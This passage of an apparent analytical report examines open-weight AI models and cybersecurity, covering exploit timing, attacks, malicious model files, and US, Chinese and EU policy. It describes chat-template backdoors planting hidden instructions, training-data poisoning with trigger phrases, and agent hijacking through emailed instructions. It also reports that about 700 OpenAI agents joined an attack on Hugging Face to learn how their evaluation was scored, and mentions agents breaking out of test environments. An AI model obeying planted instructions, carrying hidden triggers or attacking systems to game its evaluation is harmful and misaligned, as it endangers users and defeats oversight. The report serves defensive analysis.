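The 14-day row applies when a fix misses one weekly update, for example because the developers first try it in a test version. If fixes became public evenly throughout the week and always went into the next update, the average exposure would be 1.8 days for the slower exploit and 3 days for the faster one. Installing an update three days late may add up to three days to any of these figures.

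Browser makers can shorten the gap by keeping a fix private until they are ready to release it. This is awkward for open-source projects, whose contributors expect to work in public. Hiding the code may also become less effective. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed by examining the compiled program, although Epoch has not tested open-weight models on this.

Epoch's study establishes that developers should no longer count on exploits taking weeks of expert work, though Epoch stresses that it does not settle whether open weights help attackers or defenders more overall. When defenders find and repair more flaws, they also publish more fixes, and attackers can study each fix to target users who have not yet installed it.

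### Lambert's prediction

On 6 October, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that events had already disproved the worst fears. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level to Mythos Preview, which people had described as a new kind of weapon. Yet more than a month after Zhipu published the weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have caused more security incidents, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than causing a sudden jump.

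Lambert deserves credit for treating the warnings as predictions that could turn out wrong. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread, though it gave no date.

But a quiet September is weak evidence of what a leak in April would have caused. By the time Zhipu published GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months and had found thousands of flaws. An attacker with an equally strong model in April would have faced software that nobody had yet searched in this way. A month is also a short time for criminals to learn to use a new model, build tools around it and choose targets.

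Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after several weeks of bad security news. He largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he now described as an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. But he still thought the word suited people who, like him, had already expected a difficult period. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

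He used Epoch's Firefox study to argue that an exploit alone does no harm, since an attacker also has to get people to visit the malicious page. That is true, but criminals have long sent deceptive links and taken over websites that people already visit. GLM-5.3 made a step that used to require rare skill easier, and attackers already knew how to do many of the others.

### The October vulnerabilities

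The news that made Lambert reconsider included a series of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which some called "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

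Closed models therefore helped find the month's most prominent flaws, and the people using them were trying to get the flaws repaired. PHP2Shell is better evidence that AI has made old flaws much easier for anyone to find, and it would be wrong to cite it as harm from open weights.

Even so, defenders had a difficult few days. Word of the flaws leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

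More disclosures do not necessarily mean that software has become less safe, because the flaws existed before anyone reported them and reporting them allows someone to repair them. The repairs are a burden on the people who have to make them. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that security incident responders were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. He was more cautious about a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance at the end of October, because that industry had suffered large hacks long before these models existed.

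### Attacks with open and closed models

In August 2026 researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported this on the day Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, so the attackers cannot have used that model's published weights. An agent is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and some open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight model at all.

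The Japanese institute mentions reports of a clearer case, in which attackers ran an open-weight model on a cloud system they had taken over. This gave them a private model and left the victim to pay for running it.

The best-documented cases of AI-assisted attacks still involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work.

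Some closed models have also attacked outside systems without anyone telling them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring their evaluation. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a Wired article reposted by ChinaTechNews, reports that Anthropic and independent researchers had also disclosed cases of agents breaking out of test environments.

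| Incident | AI involved | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic |
| Spying on about 30 targets, 2025 | Claude (closed) | Anthropic |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI agents (closed) | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, August 2026 | Open-source agents | Dream, an outside company |

These cases show that keeping weights private does not prevent serious incidents, but they are a poor guide to how often attackers use each kind of model. Counting them could overstate the relative danger of closed models, because developers were better placed to see the incidents involving those models. Anthropic could see what its customers were doing, and OpenAI was running its own agents. No developer had a similar view of the attack on Taiwan, so an outside company had to discover how the attackers had worked.

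### What the lack of attributed attacks shows

By 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. An attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with a provider, which is why Saxe feared such models. The victim may find the attacker's programs or see unusual traffic, but this evidence may not show whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

Someone who rents GLM-5.3 from a hosting company leaves records, but these only help if the host notices and acts on them. Epoch used paid providers, including Zhipu, for its Firefox experiments, and none blocked the work. The model never refused either. Epoch had described the task as a security exercise, and a criminal could do the same.

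A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none happened when attacks are harder to detect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals are using GLM-5.3 in serious attacks, and that if they are, there is only a 10% chance anyone would have discovered and announced it within five weeks. Hearing nothing in that time should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 47%.

Suppose the same person thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has caused widespread disruption, such as hospitals and banks going offline in many countries. People would notice the disruption even if they could not identify the model. If there is a 95% chance that such disruption would become public, hearing nothing should reduce the person's estimate from 50% to about 5%.

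These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate where Lambert's argument is strong and where it is weak. The absence of a visible disaster is good evidence that publishing a model like GLM-5.3 does not cause one within weeks, but almost no evidence that criminals have not used the model. It is also weak evidence that spies have not used it, since they try to avoid visible damage and may stay inside a network for months before anyone finds them.

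### What defenders gained

Defenders' gains are easier to document than attackers', since security teams want people to know about the flaws they repair. The largest reported total comes from Fasano and colleagues, who write that defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. That is about four times the number in Zhipu's register on 18 August, but the two totals may count different things, and neither shows how many flaws were repaired.

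Glasswing's main advantage was that participants could start in April, while the public could not download a comparable model until the end of August. If participants fixed a flaw in that period and users installed the fix, people with GLM-5.3 could not exploit it. Organisations outside the programme benefited only if a participant happened to examine the software they used.

GLM-5.3 gave those outsiders a tool they could use themselves. Zhipu launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan programs for flaws, and offered scans to maintainers of open-source projects. The low price helps small teams, but attackers get it too. The Japanese institute estimated that running all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679, or about $17 each.

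Finding possible flaws quickly can also create a backlog of reports that people have to check. In an earlier experiment connected with CyberGym, another security test, AI agents caused 759 crashes in open-source programs. Experts examined the crashes and found only nine distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities, about one for every 84 crashes. Newer models are probably more accurate, but a volunteer who maintains a project alone may still receive more reports than they can handle.

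The Japanese institute suggests using models' test results to decide which flaws to fix first. If an open-weight model can exploit a particular flaw, a company could check whether it uses the affected software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether the fix is already installed. The institute has not tested whether this would improve companies' decisions. It also warns companies not to postpone a fix just because a model failed to exploit the flaw in a test.

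On the public evidence, defenders gained more than attackers from this generation of models up to the end of October. Defenders found thousands of flaws, while few attacks with open models were reported, and none of the serious ones involved GLM-5.3. The true difference is probably smaller than it looks, because defenders publish their successes and attackers hide theirs. Much of the defenders' gain came from closed models, including Mythos Preview and those that researchers used to find the PHP flaws, so it is weak evidence that publishing GLM-5.3 itself improved security.

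The balance also depends on how quickly people install security updates. If a browser updates itself every week, attackers have a few days to use a new exploit. A hospital device or an old router may go years without an update, and finding its flaws does little to help its owner if nobody fixes them. An attacker who finds those flaws with a private copy of GLM-5.3 can keep using them for as long as the device stays in service.

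## Risks to those who run downloaded models

A hospital that downloads GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its own software also brings an outsider's product into its network. The files may contain malware, and the model's training may have left it with a hidden behaviour. Someone may trick the model into misusing the hospital's accounts, or the model may write code with new flaws. Malicious files are mainly a problem with downloads, but closed models share the other three risks to some degree.

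### Malicious files on model-sharing sites

Weights are only numbers, but a download often contains more than weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by the independent researcher halaali198 (March 2026), describes a supposed Qwen2 model that had no weights. It was a 10-kilobyte file in pickle, a format that can run code as it loads, and loading it gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The file had been on Hugging Face for three days and had been downloaded 108 times. Some of the site's scanners had passed it, and the others had not yet checked it.

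Other attackers imitate well-known developers. In May someone copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, and the copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the page told users to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads, which HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two auto-generated patterns, so the page's popularity was not evidence that the model was genuine.

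The latest attacks used GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a 26 November scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total.

One attacker added a Windows program to the end of two model files, past the point where software for running models stops reading. The program stayed inactive at first. The attacker then rewrote the models' chat templates, which are small programs that arrange each conversation into the text a model reads. The new templates gave the models a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a command that would start the Windows program if a user copied and ran it.

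The other attacker targeted agents. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) had shown in February that this method could steal login details and plant malicious code through two existing agent programs. Another file format, safetensors, prevents the first attacker's trick because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but it does not prevent malicious templates because the template comes in a separate file.

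By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five models, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). But one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models, and people who had already downloaded the models still had them.

Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the scan counted only what was online that day. Two days earlier, Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories after the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model that could run an attacker's code when someone loaded it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog found no real victims.

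The risk is also higher for people who look for unofficial versions. Uploaders advertised at least four of the five GGUF models as "uncensored" or something similar, meaning that someone had altered the models to stop refusing requests. Large developers rarely offer such versions, so anyone who wants one usually has to trust a stranger.

### Behaviour planted through training data

All these attacks were in the files around the weights. An attacker could instead plant a backdoor in the weights themselves by "poisoning" the training data, which means adding examples that train the model to behave differently when its input contains a trigger.

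Researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

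Attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total.

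The team also poisoned fine-tuning data, which is a more direct concern for adopters. It trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

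The method also worked on the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But someone who repackages an open-weight model chooses all the fine-tuning data, so they have an easier task than someone who posts poisoned pages online.

The study did not find a backdoor in any model that people use. Its largest model was small by current standards, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, than to make a model produce gibberish. It also thinks attackers would find it harder to get their text into a developer's training data than to write enough of it.

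The team also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In one experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The study provides good evidence that a larger training set does not protect a model by diluting the poison, but only weak evidence about how often attackers could succeed in practice.

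### Agents that obey the wrong instructions

A model without a backdoor can still act against its user. Suppose a company's agent sorts incoming email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The model processes its user's instructions and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the emailed instruction. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

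CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once, some far more often than others, and the more capable models were not always more secure.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests,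 compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI ran these tests in a simulated environment, so they do not show that anyone had hijacked DeepSeek agents in real companies. The 12-fold ratio also gives little indication of how often an attack would succeed, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. CAISI also did not show that DeepSeek had deliberately made its models easy to hijack, because a poorly defended model would give the same result.

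The findings concerned three models from one company, so it is risky to generalise from them. When NIST published them, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But when CAISI tested another model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026, no attack hijacked it. For each of four malicious tasks, CAISI tried the best of 31 publicly known attacks, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents.

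CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood the attacks longer than the other Chinese open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, and CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese models. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the closed models had filters, so some of the gap between them and GLM-5.2 may come from protections that users of open models could add themselves.

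### Insecure code

A programmer who uses a model can introduce a vulnerability without an attacker being involved. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant details about a customer affected the security of DeepSeek-R1's code. The security company gave the model each of 50 programming tasks with each of 121 customer descriptions, and repeated every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

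CrowdStrike found vulnerabilities in 19% of the answers when the description contained no trigger words, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Each description had 250 answers, so 68 programs were vulnerable instead of about 48. This seems to be the largest increase among many comparisons, so chance may account for part of it.

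Another language model judged the code. CrowdStrike compared its judgments with a person's scores for 85 answers and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. That is accurate enough to detect a broad pattern, but leaves some doubt about small differences.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow China's political rules may have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which then affected the code it wrote. The tests don't establish this explanation or show that later Chinese models have the same problem.

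The model produced vulnerable programs 19% of the time even when the prompt mentioned nothing political. For most adopters, this is more important than the effect of the trigger words, because it means programmers need to review the model's code whoever their customer is.

### Country of origin and place of use

Chinese models raise two separate concerns that people often combine: what the developer trained the model to do and who receives the user's data. VentureBeat, for example, listed CrowdStrike's findings alongside an exposed DeepSeek database and flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The database and the app were part of DeepSeek's own services, so those flaws do not affect a bank that runs the weights on its own machines. The code problem CrowdStrike found does affect the bank, because CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without DeepSeek's app or API.

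Model weights cannot open an internet connection, so a local copy sends nothing back to its developer by itself. However, the software around the model can send data out. If a company gives an agent access to email or the web, a hijacked agent can send out confidential files even though the model runs in the company's own building. A script included in the download can do the same.

A downloaded model keeps the behaviour it learned in training wherever it runs. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 for code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, it refused 45% of the time, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. A news organisation might reject a model for this reason even if no data left its offices.

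### Local and hosted risks compared

| Concern | Closed model from a provider | Open-weight model on the adopter's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | Goes to the provider | Stays inside unless connected software sends it out |
| Changes to the model | The provider can make them without asking | The adopter decides when to switch versions |
| Outages | Customers wait for the provider | The adopter has to repair its own system |
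| Withdrawn access | The provider or a government can cut customers off | Nobody can remotely withdraw the copy |
| Malicious model files | The provider handles the files | The adopter has to check each download |
| Agent hijacking | Possible, though the provider can add defences | Possible, and the adopter has to add defences |
| Hidden behaviour | Customers can test only the answers | The adopter can also examine the weights |

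OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update and the June 2026 access order both caused problems for people using hosted models. The owner of a local copy avoids both problems, but may keep running a model with a known fault.

A small company with no security staff is probably safer with a reputable hosted service, unless its data is too sensitive to send out. If it ran a downloaded model, it would have to secure the model, the surrounding software and the machines itself. An organisation that already runs its own secure systems has more to gain from a local copy. Renting an open-weight model from a host is a compromise. The customer still sends its data outside, but can move to another host if the first one fails or changes its terms.

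### What an adopter can check

Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, writes that many organisations adopt open weights for their lower cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks. The file attacks are the easiest to guard against:

- Download from the developer's own account, and compare the file's fingerprint with any that the developer has published. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and any alteration changes it. KIberblick used one to identify the malicious file on Ollama without downloading it.
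- Choose safetensors where possible, and don't run scripts from the model's page. Leave off the setting that allows a model to load its own code, which the fake Llama model relied on.
- Read the chat template or scan it. Düzgün recommends a free tool, gguf-radar, that finds suspicious templates and extra data without running the file.

A matching fingerprint shows that the adopter has the same file as the developer, but not that the developer's file is safe. The adopter still has to test how the model behaves. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. A company could include its own name, location and customers in the tests, since R1 responded to such details. For an agent, the tests should also include hostile emails and documents.

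None of these tests can rule out a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, there are 8 quadrillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a thousand every second would need about 250,000 years to try them all. Testing phrases similar to the trigger may not help either, because Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models usually behaved normally when given such phrases.

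Measuring the model's inner workings can narrow the search for a backdoor, but nobody can yet read the weights and list everything a model will do. The adopter usually cannot search the training data for poisoned examples either. More training on clean data might weaken a backdoor, but without knowing the trigger, the adopter could not confirm that the backdoor was gone.

Adopters can still limit the harm a hidden behaviour could do by running the model on a machine with no internet connection, giving it only the files it needs and requiring a person to approve any payment or message. These limits also help against hijacking, though they make an agent less useful. A model that reads contracts on an isolated machine might still misstate a clause, but it could not send the contracts to anyone.

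## Whether companies will keep publishing their strongest models

Organisations that rely on open-weight models need someone to keep publishing new ones. Companies could continue to publish small or older models while selling their best ones only as hosted services. They could also publish their best models and still fall further behind the closed labs. The lag between open-weight and closed models will stay at a few months only if companies close to the frontier frequently publish their strongest models.

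### Reasons to expect more releases

Several companies have said they will publish more models. On 23 October 2026, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the government paperwork needed to publish several recent and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Meta promised in August to publish Muse Spark 1.2. Companies can easily change such plans, as Meta did when it turned away from open weights in 2025 and came back a year later.

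Competition among Chinese developers is probably a stronger reason to keep publishing. In August, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. If Moonshot stopped publishing, its customers could move to a free model from Zhipu or DeepSeek, so no company wants to be the first to stop. But this holds only while the companies are evenly matched, because a developer well ahead of the others would have a model worth charging for.

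American companies have also returned to open weights. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, and Amazon added Ergo on 1 December. These releases are good evidence that companies will keep publishing some models, but weak evidence that they will publish their best. Meta distilled Glimmer from a stronger model that it kept closed, and OpenAI launched GPT-5, which is closed, two days after it published gpt-oss. On 3 December Raschka put Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models.

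Both governments say they want open models. In August 2025 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

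A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that leading Chinese developers were covering heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Both committees' chairmen want a tougher line on China, so they had reason to stress the state's role. If the report is right, Chinese developers can publish for longer without making a profit, but whether they keep publishing also depends more on what the Chinese government wants.

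### Pressures towards closure

Training costs are rising faster than most publishers can easily afford. Zhipu's research spending grew by a third in a year and was more than twice its revenue. Charging more is difficult while rivals give away similar models. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, but Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) links to a report that the company cut them by up to 60% on 9 September. The simplest way to earn more from a strong model is to stop letting other companies host it.

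The fall in AI shares in late 2026 adds to the pressure, because some publishers pay for research by selling shares. Zhipu's adjusted loss for the first half of 2026 was about $290 million. At its August valuation of $71 billion, it could have covered a year of such losses by issuing new shares worth less than 1% of the company. If the share price fell by 90%, it would need to issue about 8%, which would be painful but possible if investors still wanted the shares. A longer slump could do more damage by making investors demand profits instead of growth.

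Measures against distillation are more likely to slow Chinese developers than to stop them from publishing their models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. If such measures work, Chinese developers will take longer to match new closed models. They could still publish what they build, and they would have a reason to, because a weaker model would be harder to sell as a closed product.

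Security worries are growing in both countries. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is more serious than most of the earlier reported attacks with open models. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so the use of its model does not by itself show that publication made the attack possible. But a few more cases like this would make it harder for any government to defend open releases.

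### What China allows

China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should encourage "open source and openness". His next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable, and China's rules on generative AI also give development and security equal weight. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance development and security, and disagrees with observers who took Xi's speech as a decision to keep publishing whatever the risk.

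In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a new Chinese safety framework as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open weights. The framework warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but offered little to prevent it. By July 2026, Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

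The Ministry of Commerce published a milder proposal on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and agents. One stated aim was to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and left out technology that was already public. Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day the proposal was published, and the public could comment until 15 November.

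Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could carry on with business "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after registration began, so the new system did not stop the year's strongest open release.

The proposal could still encourage companies to close their models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposal does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API. A company could therefore sell hosted access abroad without approval, but might need approval to publish its weights. Registration also gives officials a chance to object to a particular model. They approved the first applicants quickly, but those approvals show little about how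 they would treat a model with much stronger hacking skills.

### The debate in Washington

The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models several times before the argument became public. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025, all blocked by officials who opposed regulation. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, when Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 revived the idea. The table also includes a disclosure plan from 2026.

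| Proposal | Who considered it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | Commerce Department, 2025 | Dropped, then threatened again in July 2026 |
| Warn companies against Chinese models | National Security Agency and National Cyber Director's office, 2025 | Dropped |
| Make companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches | White House, 2025 | Dropped |
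| Use supply-chain rules against Chinese models | Commerce Department, 2025 | Dropped |
| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Treasury and White House technology office, 2026 | Under discussion in November |

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, blamed the leading closed labs for the renewed push, writing that they wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that those labs or their allies had proposed a ban every few months, but Anthropic publicly denied ever seeking one. OpenAI's Greg Brockman avoided criticising the plan directly but told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026).

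Within days the administration shifted focus from open weights to distillation. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation but condemned covert copying on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over it (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). Focusing on distillation let officials threaten Moonshot without opposing the open models that many American companies use.

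In August the Trump administration finalized a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release, which leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought officials seemed more afraid of a few closed labs dominating AI than of Chinese competition. The administration could still extend the scheme to open models later, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

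No ban had followed by early December. Businesses wanted cheap models, and American developers offered few good substitutes. The administration also disliked regulation and wanted to protect its trade truce with China. MEXC's *DeepSeek escapes US blacklist as Trump prioritizes China trade truce* (2026) reports that, to protect the truce, officials decided in June not to blacklist DeepSeek. MEXC is a weak source, however, because it is a cryptocurrency exchange that republished the story. The public record does not show which reason mattered most.

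Congress has concentrated on promoting American alternatives to Chinese models. In September it advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). The two House committees' November recommendations also begin with building an American alternative. On 2 December, Dille reported that the Business Software Alliance was still lobbying to protect access (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026)), so the industry evidently does not consider the matter settled.

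The disclosure plan is the mildest proposal. A company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to name the model on its website. Officials hope embarrassment will discourage companies from using Chinese models, but it was unclear in November whether the plan had much support.

### What one country's ban could achieve

A US ban on Chinese models would affect large, visible companies most. Cloud providers would probably stop hosting the models, and businesses with lawyers and auditors would stop using them. But anyone could still download the weights from a site abroad or copy them from a friend. For this reason, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) describes an outright ban as nearly impossible to enforce.

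Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" Qwen and runs the result on its own systems. Banning such models would disrupt American products, but exempting them would let companies avoid the ban by retraining and renaming a Chinese model.

| Purpose of a US ban | Likely effect |
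|---|---|
| Reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese models | Large, if they can find affordable replacements |
| Protect users from hidden flaws | Some, if the replacements are safer |
| Reduce Chinese developers' income | Some, though they could sell elsewhere |
| Stop criminals and foreign spies from using the models | Very small |
| Help American defenders | Probably negative, since they would lose useful tools |

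Putting a lab on the Entity List would do less than a ban. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company, so it can make chips harder to buy, but it does not remove published weights from the internet. A source close to the administration told Axios that listing a lab would effectively cut off American access to its models without a licence, but Zhipu is already on the list, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the July break-in.

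Some proposals would make access to the American market depend on safety. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends testing every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and letting companies sell those that pass. This would give a developer that wants American customers a reason to make its models safer before publishing them. It would not affect a developer that doesn't want those customers, or an attacker who has already downloaded a model that failed.

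A developer's home government has much more power. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Existing copies would remain, but the lag would grow until a developer elsewhere published something better than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of how long that might take. Closed models first reached Kimi's score at the start of September 2026. If the best American open models stayed about 175 days behind, as Ergo was at its release, one would reach that score in late February 2027. The lag behind closed models would then have grown from about three months to nearly six. This assumes that American developers keep their pace without new Chinese models to learn from, which may be optimistic. On these figures, a Chinese ban would give defenders up to three more months with each new ability, but it would not end open releases.

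### The European Union's rules

The EU allows open weights but regulates the most powerful models whether or not their developers publish them. The AI Act of 2024 excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators. They must still follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

A developer loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A developer that publishes weights has to do most of this work before release, whereas a developer of a closed model can meet some of these duties by monitoring how customers use the model.

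The threshold is a poor guide to hacking ability. By a common estimate, training takes about six calculations per token for each weight the model uses. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its weights for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which works out to 240 billion calculations per token. A model of this design would therefore pass the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens, and developers may be able to build a dangerous model with less training. The European Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk, but only after it notices the danger.

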